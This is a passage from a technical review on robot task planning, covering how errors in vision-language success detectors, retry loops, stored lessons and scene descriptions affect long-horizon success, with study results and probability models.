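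Guo and colleagues measured the consequences on a real sorting task. They built eight versions of PLanAR, each using a single VLM for both planning and checking, and ran 20 trials of each. Some versions used a separate program, LangSAM, to locate objects. The team also tested the models' planning and step-by-step checking separately. The checking test used 61 cases from real runs, with three answers per case.

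| Version | Correct checks | Correct plans | Sorting trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 92.3% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with LangSAM | 98.4% | 92.3% | 70% |
| Gemini Robotics | 95.1% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 74.6% | 30.8% | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.4% | 92.3% | 10% |
| GPT-4o with LangSAM | 68.9% | 48.1% | 5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 64.8% | 17.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 with LangSAM | 58.2% | 46.2% | 0% |

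The three versions with the weakest checkers almost never finished the task. Guo and colleagues attribute the failures of GPT-5.2 and Qwen-VL-Max mainly to wrong checks, which add up because sorting three objects takes six checks. Even with accurate checking, Gemini 3 Pro completed only 10% of its trials until LangSAM took over locating objects.

The table alone can't show that checking was the cause, because the models that checked badly also planned badly. The planning test included harder tasks, such as crosswords and kitchen work, so its scores may understate how well the models planned for sorting. The team's breakdown of what went wrong in each trial is stronger evidence. The checking scores also don't separate false successes from phantom failures, and they cover only 61 cases, so a checker with a true error rate of almost 5% could still get all of them right.

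A detector that rarely passes a failed step can still report many phantom failures. On still images from *LADDER*, the benchmark's default checker, Gemini 3.7 Flash, recognised 96.6% of unfinished subgoals but only 59.4% of finished ones, which gives a = 0.03 and b = 0.41. A robot with this checker would seldom move on too early but would often be told to repeat a finished subgoal.

In the full runs, the robot never attempted many later subgoals because it was still retrying earlier ones. False reports of failure can't explain all of this, since a version that used the simulator to judge whether steps had succeeded had the same problem. Many retries followed real failures by the controller.

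A poor detector can be worse than none. *Guardian* tested a general VLM, not trained on robot failures, in an existing robot control system. The VLM was bad at telling successes from failures, and *Guardian* reports that it harmed performance in runs that would otherwise have gone normally. The detector trained on robot failures raised the system's average success rate from 0.45 to 0.54.

### Corrupting the verdicts on purpose

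In most experiments, a robot with a worse success detector also differs in other ways. In a June 2026 study at Google DeepMind, Hu and colleagues changed only the detector's verdicts. They simulated a two-armed robot in which the detector, rather than a timer, ended each command. One series of runs added false successes and another added phantom failures, with a corruption probability of 10%, 30% or 50%.

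At a 10% error rate, neither error reduced performance, which even rose slightly. At higher rates, false successes reduced performance drastically and phantom failures reduced it moderately. The study reports these results only in a plot, so the size of each drop is uncertain.

Each figure in the uncorrupted results covers five tasks, with 200 trials per task and a two-minute limit per trial.

| Tasks | Success detector | Fixed eight-second timer |
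|---|---|---|
| Short | 74.7% | 75.8% |
| Long, with several skills | 57.4% | 52.4% |
| Indirect instructions, such as "Put the sourest fruit in the bowl" | 80.9% | 72.6% |

An accurate detector added about five points on the long tasks and eight on the indirect ones. If a detector's mistakes took away more than that, the robot would do better with a timer.

Hu and colleagues suggest that false successes do more harm because the planner treats an unfinished command as complete and issues a new one. A false failure has a milder effect in this system. The VLA keeps working on the finished command until a later check ends it, without being ordered to grasp again.

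The way they added errors also made phantom failures easy to recover from, because each check had its own independent chance of being wrong. If every check misses a completed command with probability b, the chance that n checks in a row all miss it is

P(n misses in a row) = bⁿ

With b = 0.5, this probability falls to about 3% after five checks. But a real detector's errors may well be correlated from one image to the next, as Hu and colleagues warn. If they were perfectly correlated, the probability would stay at 50% however many checks the detector made. In a separate test, Hu and colleagues found that long waits between the planner's turns made multi-step tasks run out of time. A persistent phantom failure could have the same effect.

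The simulator also helped by supplying accurate data. The detector read this data directly, including which objects were touching, so it made few mistakes beyond those the researchers added. In the study's standard set-up, the planner also received a scene description based on the same contact data. After a false report that the banana was in the bowl, the planner could still read that the banana was touching the table. A planner that relied on a camera would have less chance of correcting the error.

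Hu and colleagues also ran a real robot with a detector that used no simulator data. Their best system put 12 of 15 fruits on the right plates, compared with 9 for a simpler planner and 3 for the VLA alone. But these systems differed in several parts, and the team didn't corrupt the detector's verdicts on the real robot.

The experiment is good evidence that false successes do more harm than false failures in a loop like this one, but it doesn't show that the same is true for every robot. In PLanAR, a success misreported as a failure can trigger a new grasp, and models such as GPT-5.2 repeat the mistake.

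### The cost of relying on the robot's own checks

Another way to measure the harm is to replace a robot's verdicts with correct ones and see how much the robot improves. Grant, Rothenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints*, did this in simulation with a system called SPARK. A language model writes the plan, and the robot uses its cameras to find each object again when a skill needs it. If an attempt at the task fails, the robot pulls its arm back, looks again and requests a new plan, at most twice.

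The team compared two rules for deciding after each attempt whether the robot should retry, running 3,000 trials with each. One rule used the simulator's own success check, and the other used only the robot's checks. Everything else stayed the same. The robot succeeded in 77.8% of trials with the simulator's check and 74.4% with its own, a difference of 3.4 points (95% interval 0.9 to 6.4).

SPARK's checks can pass a failed step. The grasp check measures the gap between the fingers, so it passes when the gripper holds the wrong object. The placement check passes if the object is detected above its target, but also if the cameras can't find the object. In a smaller experiment, two failed attempts passed because the check compared only horizontal positions and the object had landed close to the target position but outside the container.

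The effect of the simulator's verdicts varied widely between tasks. They led to 101 more successes overall, and 71 of these came from two of the benchmark's 30 tasks, the wine rack and the plate push. The table shows the largest differences and, for comparison, a task that had none.

| Task (50 trials per rule) | Simulator decides | Robot's checks decide |
|---|---|---|
| Wine rack, changed task | 35 | 2 |
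| Plate push, objects moved beforehand | 34 | 12 |
| Plate push, changed task | 15 | 2 |
| Ketchup into basket, objects moved beforehand | 13 | 0 |
| Bowl onto plate, objects moved beforehand | 50 | 50 |

Grant and colleagues don't explain why these tasks suffered most, but the pattern shows that an average of 3.4 points is a poor guide to any particular task. Retries at the right moments turned an almost useless wine rack skill into a usable one.

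The gap was also larger when objects moved during the task. In one test, the simulator slid the target object 10 cm while the robot was working. The robot followed fixed plans with no checks of their own, so it relied mainly on detecting empty or slipped grasps. It succeeded in 90 of 150 trials this way and in 111 when the simulator's verdict could also trigger a retry, a difference of 14 percentage points.

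These comparisons combine both kinds of error. If the robot's check passes a failed attempt, the trial ends too soon. If the check rejects a finished task, the robot tries again and may undo its work. The comparisons also leave out the possible further benefit of correct verdicts after every grasp, because the simulator's verdict came only after a whole attempt.

*LADDER* allows a similar estimate for robots that check each subgoal. Three of its systems used the same VLA:

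| Source of the verdict | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None; the robot moves on when the gripper reopens | 21.7% |
| VLM | 25.0% |
| Simulator | 29.6% |

The gap of about 4.6 points between the last two can't all come from wrong verdicts, because the simulator version also received a correct list of subgoals and moved on as soon as each one was complete. The VLM check didn't help on one of the three groups of tasks, where the robot completed 28.1% of tasks without it and 25.6% with it, a difference within the margin of error.

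All three success rates are low because the VLA often failed to move the objects correctly, and feedback can't fix a skill that keeps failing. Better feedback therefore helps a robot most when it usually succeeds on a second or third try.

### Checking every step or only the result

Checking after every step limits how far a mistake can spread, but each check takes time and may report a failure that didn't happen. In PLanAR's tests, one check took about 5 seconds with Gemini 3 Flash and about 24 with Qwen-VL-Max. For some of their longer tasks, Guo and colleagues turned off the checks after each action and kept only the final check.

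They examined this trade-off by comparing a robot with no checks, one with a single check at the end, and one that checked every action. In some runs, a person moved an object as the robot tried to grasp it, or moved the target during the last placement.

The type of task made a large difference. In a stacking task, the person moved the first block during the grasp. Without any checks, the robot never built the correct stack, because every later block depended on the first. With only a final check, it detected the problem after adding the other blocks to the faulty stack, and planning from this more complicated situation took extra actions and time. When the robot checked every action, it could correct the first mistake before adding more blocks.

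Errors matter less in sorting because one misplaced object rarely affects the next. Guo and colleagues conclude that occasional checks are enough for such tasks, while tasks with dependent steps or frequent disturbances need a check after each action. The apple task is closer to stacking, since the robot can't place an apple it never picked up. If the robot discovers the missed grasp only at the end, it also has to reopen the drawer.

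This advice assumes a reliable checker. The experiment didn't vary the checker's accuracy, and its scores and times appear only in a plot. A checker that is right 58% of the time, as GPT-5.2 was in the separate test, could interrupt many steps that had worked if it checked every action.

### When a wrong verdict becomes a lesson

In the systems above, a misreported outcome harms only the current task, but a robot that learns from its own experience can carry the mistake into later tasks.

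*A Pragmatist Robot* describes PragmaBot, a system with two memories. The short-term memory lists each action in the current task and the detector's feedback on it. When the detector reports that the whole task is complete, the VLM, which also plans the actions and judges their results, summarises this list as a lesson. The system stores the lesson in long-term memory with the instruction and a description of the starting scene. For a new task, it retrieves the lessons whose instructions and scenes are most similar and adds them to the planner's prompt.

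Suppose a robot is told to pick up an apple partly behind a can. The gripper closes in front of the apple, but from the camera's angle the apple seems to be between the fingers, so the detector reports that the task is complete. The robot could then store the lesson that reaching straight for the apple works, and the planner would receive this advice the next time an apple is behind a can.

A failure report that is false can lead to a more believable wrong lesson. Suppose the robot picks up the apple, but the detector reports a failure. The planner attributes the failure to the can and has the robot push it aside. The detector correctly reports that the next grasp succeeded, and the planner stores a lesson to move the can first. Following this lesson may only add an unnecessary push each time. But the lesson is stored as text, without the images that would reveal the false report. The published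 algorithm only adds lessons and has no step for removing bad ones.

*A Pragmatist Robot* reports that the detector made both kinds of error in picking tasks, with 3 false successes and 4 phantom failures, each out of 60. Most of the false successes occurred when the object was still on the table but appeared to be inside the gripper, as in the example above.

The researchers didn't test the planner with lessons based on misreported outcomes in its long-term memory. They built a memory of 100 entries, four from the robot's own difficult tasks and 96 from simpler ones, and kept it fixed during the evaluation, so no new errors could enter it.

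The results show that the planner relies heavily on the lessons it retrieves. Across 12 scenarios, long-term memory raised the first-try success rate from 22% to 80%, so a wrong lesson could plausibly lower it substantially. The planner doesn't always follow its lessons, which may give some protection. Seven of the 19 failed trials involved reasoning errors, most often because the VLM rejected a retrieved lesson as not fitting the scene. Ignoring the lesson was a mistake in those trials, but it would help if the lesson were wrong.

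Other systems also store verdicts in memory. Hu and colleagues had a VLM summarise ten earlier runs of the same task from a record of each command and whether the robot had completed it. The summary raised success on long tasks from 52.4% to 60.0%. An occasional wrong verdict might have little influence among ten runs, but a detector that made the same mistake every time would make a false pattern look well supported. They didn't test summaries based on corrupted verdicts.

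SPARK can also save a plan that worked and show it to the planner later, although Grant and colleagues turned this feature off for their experiments. Navasardyan and colleagues warn that a wrong verdict can keep a failed attempt in the training data, in which case the error can also reach the robot's controller.

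## How do small error rates add up over a long task?

When PLanAR sorts three objects, it makes six checks. Guo and colleagues calculate that if each check is right 90% of the time, all six are right in about 53% of trials (0.9⁶). If each is right 50% of the time, this falls to about 1.6% (0.5⁶). Their pseudocode runs a check before and after each of the six actions, and at 90% accuracy all twelve checks would be right in about 28% of trials (0.9¹²).

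The calculation assumes that checks are independent and that any wrong check ruins the trial. With the checkers' measured accuracies, it predicts success rates of 74% for Gemini Robotics and 17% for Qwen3-VL-Plus. In their 20 trials, the actual rates were 50% and 25%. The actual rate can be lower than predicted because robots also fail for reasons other than wrong checks, or higher because they can recover from a wrong check.

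A more realistic calculation lets the robot retry. The error rates used for it here are round numbers chosen for illustration, not measurements.

### Retrying until the detector reports success

Suppose the kitchen robot repeats each step until the detector reports success. Each attempt works with probability p. As before, a is the rate of false successes and b is the rate of phantom failures.

| Attempt | Verdict | Probability | What the robot does |
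|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Success | p(1 − b) | Moves on correctly |
| Works | Failure | pb | Repeats a finished step |
| Fails | Success | (1 − p)a | Moves on too early |
| Fails | Failure | (1 − p)(1 − a) | Retries correctly |

The robot moves on only after a "success" verdict, so the probability that the step is truly done at that point is

q = p(1 − b) / [p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]

This assumes that p, a and b stay constant, that all attempts and verdicts are independent, and that the robot can retry without limit. Repeating a finished step only takes extra time, because the robot gets a new attempt with the same chance of success. If the robot moves on too early, it never returns to the step and the task fails.

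With p = 0.8 and b = 0.1, the results are:

| Feedback | One step (q) | Six steps (q⁶) | Task length at which half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one attempt per step | 0.80 | 0.26 | 3 steps |
| a = 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 9 steps |
| a = 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 25 steps |

Even a detector that misses 30% of failures more than doubles the success rate over six steps. The formula is easier to interpret as odds:

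q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × (1 − b)/a

At p = 0.8, the odds that an attempt worked are 4 to 1. A "success" verdict from a detector with a = b = 0.1 multiplies those odds by (1 − b)/a = 9, giving 36 to 1. Because a is the denominator, small changes in it have a large effect. Raising a, the false-success rate, from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers six-step success from 0.85 to 0.53. Raising b, the false-failure rate, from 0.1 to 0.4 lowers it only to 0.78, but the robot then needs 12 attempts on average instead of 8. This fits the experiment in which Hu and colleagues corrupted a detector's verdicts and found that false successes did more harm than false failures.

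*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar model for its robot system, Thea. That model uses one accuracy for both kinds of verdict and limits the number of attempts. If the two error rates are equal and attempts are unlimited, both models give the same formula for q.

They also tested Thea's success detector on 90 moments from three robots. It classified 2 of 30 failed attempts and 4 of 30 unfinished ones as successful, and classified all 30 successes correctly. Using the average accuracy of 93%, with p = 0.8 and up to five attempts per step, they calculated that feedback raises success on a five-step task from 0.33 to 0.91. Using the separate rates for finished attempts (a = 0.067, b = 0) gives 0.92. The small sample matters more than the choice of rates, because two errors in 30 are compatible with a true a of 0.2, which would give 0.78.

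Wang and colleagues consider their model a lower bound for a well-designed system, because a robot that learns why it failed can adjust its next attempt. But a robot that repeats the same bad grasp will do worse than it would with independent attempts.

Extra retries can't raise q above the value in the formula. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for language models that generate solutions until one passes a test. False positives from the test limit accuracy, however many solutions the model generates.

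Measurements on real robots broadly support the retry model. In *Robot Utility Models* (2024), retrying on a VLM's verdict improved success by 15.6% on average over five tasks and took an average of 1.31 tries. The retry model gives 1.35 tries at p = 0.8 and a = b = 0.1.

*RoboMonitor* (2026) reports a test in which a robot packed reels. The monitor detected 15 of 18 failures with no false alarms, and the robot recovered from 13 of those 15. The robot completed 35 of 40 trials. The five lost trials match in number the three missed failures plus the two failed recoveries, as one would expect if a missed failure usually ends the task.

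### When a needless retry ruins finished work

A needless retry can also undo the finished step. In the worst case, every phantom failure ruins the step for good. The step then ends well only if the detector correctly reports every failed attempt and then the first successful one. Adding up the chances of this happening on the first attempt, the second and so on gives

q = p(1 − b) / [1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)]

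At p = 0.8 and a = b = 0.1, the success rate is 0.88 per step and 0.46 over six steps, compared with 0.85 over six steps when a needless retry is harmless. Phantom failures are now the more harmful error. Raising the missed-failure rate a to 0.3 lowers six-step success to 0.34, while raising the phantom-failure rate b to 0.3 lowers it to 0.10, well below the 0.26 expected without feedback.

In this worst case, a detector helps only if b < (1 − p)(1 − a). With a = 0.1, b must be below 0.18 for a skill that works 80% of the time, and below 0.045 for one that works 95% of the time.

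Most robot tasks fall between the two cases. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives a more general condition in an evaluation of his company's business software. Let r be the chance that a correction fixes a real failure and d the chance that a needless correction ruins a finished step. Checking and correcting once helps if

(1 − p)(1 − a)r > pbd

The left side is the share of steps the correction rescues, and the right side is the share it ruins. At p = r = 0.95 and a = b = 0.1, the robot benefits from correction as long as fewer than 45% of its needless retries ruin the finished step.

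*MOON* (2026) measured this trade-off for agents that navigate by following written directions. On one benchmark, 28.8% of the runs that triggered an alarm would have succeeded without intervention. Of these runs with alarms, acting on the alarm rescued 43.7% of those that would have failed and caused 44.7% of those that would have succeeded to fail. Overall, more runs succeeded because most alarms were real. The gains and losses would have been equal if 49.4% of the alarms had been false.

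### Better skills make more alarms false

The share of reported failures that are real also depends on how often the skill works:

P(failed given reported failure) = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + pb]

With a = b = 0.1:

| Skill success rate (p) | Reported failures that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.80 | 69% |
| 0.95 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 8% |

At p = 0.95, more than two thirds of the alarms are false, even though the detector's error rates haven't changed.

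*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) studied a related problem in simulation, testing monitors that watch a VLA during a task and can stop it and start again. The two main VLAs failed on 13.7% and 11.4% of attempts. The published rates for one monitor imply that about 66% of its alarms corresponded to real failures with one VLA and 49% with the other.

To decide whether stopping was worthwhile, they set the cost of a reset at ten times that of a typical successful attempt. The highest false-alarm rate at which the monitor still pays off is

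break-even b = (1 − p)/p × (cost saved per failure) / (cost of a false alarm)

For the VLA that failed more often, a monitor that stopped every failing attempt immediately would save effort equal to about 0.23 resets per failure. A false alarm would waste effort equal to about 1.3 resets, including the replacement attempt. The break-even false-alarm rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.23 / 1.3, or about 2.8%. The real monitor detected failures late and missed some, so its break-even rate was only 1.0%. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, and acting on its alarms took more effort than ignoring them, even when a reset took only twice as much effort as a successful attempt.

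On a weakened VLA that failed 34% of the time, another monitor did reduce costs. This agrees with the formula, which allows more false alarms when failures are common. However, every failure in the study was a timeout, so the numbers may not apply to dropped or broken objects.

Watson and Correll (2023), in *Optimal decision making in robotic assembly and other trial-and-error tasks*, found the same dependence for a real robot that inserted a bearing into a plate. About half of its attempts failed, so stopping early when force readings predicted failure reduced the average time to success from 101.6 to 83.4 seconds. Their model predicted the times to within 3%. In the model, the advantage of stopping early shrinks as the skill's success rate approaches one. They assumed the robot could reliably tell at the end whether the bearing was in place.

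### One check or repeated polling

The retry model uses one verdict after each attempt. Other systems poll the detector while the arm is still moving and stop at the first "done". Each check of an unfinished step is another chance for a false success. With a = 0.1 and ten independent checks,

P(at least one false "done") = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

Each check would need a false-success rate of about 1% to keep the total risk at 10%. A missed success matters less, because the next check will probably catch it.

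That second chance disappears if the errors have a lasting cause, such as an arm blocking the camera's view of the drawer. The table compares three cases over ten checks, all with a = b = 0.1 for a single check. In the middle row, 5% of steps have a lasting cause that makes every check wrong, and on the other steps each check has an independent 5.3% chance of being wrong.

| Cause of the errors | At least one false "done" on an unfinished step | Finished step missed by all ten checks |
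|---|---|---|
| Independent each time | 65% | Almost 0% |
| About half from a lasting cause | 45% | 5% |
| All from a lasting cause | 10% | 10% |

When a detector's errors are correlated rather than independent, polling it repeatedly is less likely to catch a real success but also less likely to report a false one. Running the same detector again helps only if something relevant has changed, such as the camera's view.

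The 65% figure is consistent with the experiment by Hu and colleagues, in which a 10% corruption rate did no harm. A false "done" in that experiment only gave the planner another turn, in which it could repeat the command. More frequent turns generally improved performance, which may explain the slight gain at 10%. The calculation gives the chance of stopping too early, and the task fails only if the planner doesn't notice.

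Designers can also set the alarm threshold for a whole run instead of a single check. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* sets its failure alarm threshold this way, to limit the chance of any false alarm during a successful run. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) uses the highest alarm score from each of a set of successful runs. To limit that chance to 10%, a designer sets the threshold so that about 90% of those highest scores fall below it. This works even though moments within a run are related, because each run counts only once. A designer could set the threshold for a polled success detector in the same way, using the highest "done" score from each unfinished attempt.

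The limit holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned one type of monitor for a false-alarm rate of 5%, but its rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks.

### When some runs are harder than others

Multiplying the same success rate over every step also assumes that no run is harder than another. Suppose the average rate per step is 0.9, but half the runs take place in good light, where every step works, and half in poor light, where each step works 80% of the time. Over six steps, the overall success rate is

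(1.0⁶ + 0.8⁶)/2 ≈ 0.63

This is higher than the 0.53 from using 0.9 throughout, but it averages two kinds of run with very different success rates. A robot in poor light completes the task only 26% of the time.

Evidence from language-model agents outside robotics also weighs against a constant error rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) assumes a constant rate to illustrate how errors compound, but finds that accuracy changes over a long task and that models sometimes correct earlier mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". According to the survey, runs tend either to go well or to fail badly.

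*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds moderate evidence that errors make later errors more likely. If the kitchen robot receives a false report that the apple is in the gripper, every later decision that relies on that report could be wrong, so success could fall faster than the formulas predict.

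## What happens when the planner is given a false picture of the scene?

A scene description affects the whole plan, while a success detector reports on only one step. The description can also be wrong before the robot moves. If it lists a red ball on the counter as an apple, the kitchen robot can carry out every skill correctly and still put the ball in the drawer instead of an apple. If it leaves out an apple that is there, the planner may abandon a task the robot could have finished.

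### How a scene becomes text

Turning an image into text takes three steps: finding the objects, naming them and describing how they relate.

Many recent systems find objects with an open-vocabulary detector, which accepts any phrase, such as "apple" or "blue cup", instead of a fixed set of categories. The detector draws boxes around possible matches and scores each one, and a program discards the boxes that score below a threshold. *DASH* (2025), a study of errors in VLMs, uses a detector called OWLv2 and treats the highest score of any box as the probability that the image contains the object. A VLM can also locate objects. Hu and colleagues gave theirs a list of objects and asked for at most one box for each. Their published prompt has no instructions for absent objects.

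The object names then have to match those in the rest of the robot's software. *REPLAN* (Skreta, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which the planner queries a VLM about the scene. A VLM may use several names for one object, so another model corrects its answers using a list of objects known to exist.

Boxes alone don't show how objects relate, since an apple inside a drawer and an apple held above it can produce the same overlapping boxes. Adding the objects' positions may not help, because Skreta and colleagues found that a language model couldn't work out spatial relations from them. Many systems therefore record the relations in a scene graph, a structure that links each object to the things around it. The graph in *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) has one layer for rooms, one for furniture and one for movable objects, and it stores each item's category,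 position and state. The planner can read the whole graph, or it can call functions that retrieve the parts relevant to the instruction, as *Scene Graph-Based Ambiguity Resolution in Robotic Task Planning* (Rana, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes. These functions can't return an object that the detector missed.

### Asking for something that isn't there

When a robot searches an image for an apple, some part of the image always matches better than the rest. If there is no apple on the counter, the best match may be a red ball, and only the detection threshold keeps it out of the scene description.

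Paul, Butani and Martinson (2026), in *Fast and Reliable Open-Vocabulary Object Search with Absence Detection from Robot Memory*, measured how often such searches go wrong. They ran 100 queries on stored images of each of eight apartments, and 30% of the queries named something that wasn't there. Most of their methods retrieved the five images or captions most similar to the query, then checked whether any showed the object.

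| How the system decides | Absent objects correctly rejected | Present objects found |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the captions | 8.5% | 76.8% |
| A detector, SAM 3, checks the five images | 92.5% | 63.8% |
| The language model reads the captions and SAM 3's scores | 77.5% | 78.3% |
| SAM 3 checks every stored image | 67.6% | 72.5% |

When it had only captions, the language model accepted more than nine in ten absent objects as present. Paul and colleagues explain that if a query asks for dish soap and a caption mentions a sink and a bottle of cleaner, the model may infer that dish soap is probably there too. This helps when the caption left out soap that is there, but it also leads the model to accept objects that aren't. They tested only one language model, Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, and a larger one may do better.

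SAM 3 has a separate component that estimates whether a named object is present before locating it. Checking the images with SAM 3 eliminated most phantom objects, but the system then missed more than a third of the objects that were present.

Checking every stored image produced more false matches than checking five because each image is another chance for a false match, just as each poll of a success detector is another chance for an error. SAM 3 wrongly found 32.4% of absent objects when it checked all of an apartment's 100 to 1,000 images. If every image had the same independent chance of a false match, that rate would imply a chance of about 0.04% to 0.4% per image. Five images would then produce a false match at most 2% of the time, but the actual rate was 7.5%. False matches therefore seem to cluster in images that resemble the query, which are the ones retrieval selects.

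When the query included a colour or a location, such as "backpack by the couch", methods that relied on SAM 3 to check retrieved images found a smaller share of the objects that were present, by 17 to 19 percentage points. *Fine-Grained Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Fined-Grained Prompts* (2025) describes a related fault in detectors that match single words instead of whole descriptions. Given a sentence about a plum-shaped green plastic bag of dried fruit, they can draw separate boxes for individual words. A kitchen robot that asks for "the apple in the green bowl" might get a box around an empty green bowl.

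Paul and colleagues repeated the test on a small wheeled robot in a university building, with 21 queries for present objects and 15 for absent ones. The version that retrieved captions and checked the images with SAM 3 found 18 of the present objects and made one false match. Methods without an image check returned locations for scissors and a label maker that weren't there, which would have sent the robot to look for them needlessly.

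### Why objects go missing

When a cereal box hides part of the apple, fewer pixels are left to match and the score may fall below the threshold. Whether the apple is partly or completely hidden, the robot can recover by moving its camera or the box.

Detectors also miss objects in plain view. *DASH* checked OWLv2's results by hand and found clearly visible pots and faucets that the detector had failed to recognise. OWLv2 also didn't count trucks or vans as cars, an error that depends on what the label means. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) inserted generated objects at different points in street photographs. The detector Grounding DINO often found objects in one place and missed them in others, and the misses clustered in certain parts of the picture. The study tested only street scenes, but a robot's detector could similarly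 find an apple at one end of a kitchen counter and miss it at the other.

Visual clutter can also cause failures. *Toward Accurate Long-Horizon Robotic Manipulation* (2025) reports failures on a scene too cluttered for its system to parse, although the system's planning was otherwise reliable.

Lowering the detector's threshold recovers some missed objects but lets in more phantom ones. The right setting depends on the task. A robot that fetches medicine should probably miss the bottle and ask for help rather than bring the wrong one.

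### Objects that the planner adds

A robot may also reach for an apple that isn't there because the planner included it in the plan, even though the scene description was correct. A program can catch this error by comparing the object names in the plan with those in the description. The same check can't catch an apple that the perception system reported by mistake, because that apple is in the description.

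*HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied what planners make up. It gave 12 language models an instruction and a text list of the objects in a simulated home and their states. The models had to write the goal in symbols, either as states that objects should reach, such as "drawer: closed", or as relations, such as "apple inside drawer". The main experiment used no camera or robot, so it tests how planners handle text and doesn't measure how well robots see.

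To provoke errors, the researchers made the instruction and the list disagree in four ways, producing 2,574 prompts. The kitchen examples below are illustrations.

| Mismatch | Example | Correct response | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor | The instruction also mentions a toaster that isn't on the list | Plan for the original task | 438 |
| Removed object | The list omits the apple | No plan | 1,260 |
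| Synonym | The instruction says "bucket" and the list says "pail" | Plan with the name on the list | 438 |
| Contradiction | The list comes from an unrelated scene | No plan | 438 |

They used two measures of object hallucination, meaning objects in the model's answer that aren't on the list:

CHAIR = invented objects mentioned / all objects mentioned

POPE = absent objects mentioned / absent objects checked for

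Suppose the list contains only a table and a plate, and the model's goal mentions an apple, a drawer and the table. CHAIR is 2/3, because two of the three objects mentioned aren't on the list. If the researchers check for the apple and the drawer, POPE is 2/2. Unlike POPE, CHAIR depends on how many real objects the goal mentions.

These are the CHAIR scores, as percentages, for VirtualHome, the harder of the two simulators:

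| Model | Original prompts | Distractor | Removed object | Synonym | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 12.8 | 22.8 | 8.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |
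| Mistral Large | 1.6 | 14.0 | 21.1 | 15.2 | 47.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.6 | 6.3 | 21.1 | 14.3 | 48.2 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.6 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 13.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 4.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 16.2 | 52.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Qwen-14B) | 5.6 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 14.6 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (Llama-8B) | 19.7 | 48.6 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 57.1 |

Most models invented few objects when the instruction fitted the scene. Contradictions caused the most invention in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The spread between models was even wider in BEHAVIOR, the other simulator, where Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude invented nothing in response to contradictions and Gemma-2-9B scored 73.1%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how planners perform in late 2026.

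Extra reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 36.0% on contradictions with its thinking mode on and 18.4% with it off. The written reasoning of the two small DeepSeek models sometimes included a statement that the washing machine wasn't on the list, followed by an assumption that it must be there because the task needed it.

Some of the counted errors are mild. When the model uses a synonym, it refers to the right object by the wrong name, though this can still stop a program that needs an exact match. In one distractor example, the instruction included a warning not to bump into a printer, and the model added a goal of not touching the printer. This counts as a hallucination, but a robot in a room with no printer would meet that goal automatically.

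The removed-object prompts resemble what a planner receives when a detector misses an object. Chakraborty and colleagues count any mention of the removed object as an error, which makes sense because their list defines what exists. In a real kitchen, the apple may be on the counter even though the list omits it. A planner that still mentions the apple is then right that it's there, but doesn't know where it is, so it would do better to look for the apple than to order a grasp.

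### Telling the model that it was wrong

Chakraborty and colleagues also gave three of the smaller models a chance to correct their answers, using two different messages. In one, they said only that the answer was inconsistent with the scene, and in the other they named the objects that the scene didn't contain. The table shows the share of absent objects that the models still mentioned after a contradiction (POPE).

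| Model | First answer | After the general message | After the message naming the objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 66% | 59% | 25% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67% | 61% | 35% |
| Qwen-14B | 71% | 55% | 42% |

The general message had little effect. Naming the objects worked much better, and with distractors it reduced the rate to about 5% or less in all three models. A planner can drop an unnecessary toaster and still do the task, but dropping the apple and the drawer means giving up the task, which these models seldom did.

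Naming the invented objects is easy in this experiment because the list is complete. On a robot, the planner could get the same message about an apple that is there but that the detector missed.

### Plans that invent nothing and are still wrong

When an object is missing, a planner can misuse a real one instead of inventing the missing one. When an instruction called for a washing machine and the object list had none, one model turned on the shower. Another was told to pick up a cat and stroke it. Its output stated that there was no cat, then set a goal of picking up a pair of trousers. A third dusted a bed and a door instead of a vehicle.

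For five of the larger models, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how many of the answers without invented objects were correct refusals or empty plans.

| Model | Refused when one needed object was missing | Refused after a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 43% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 19% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 17% |

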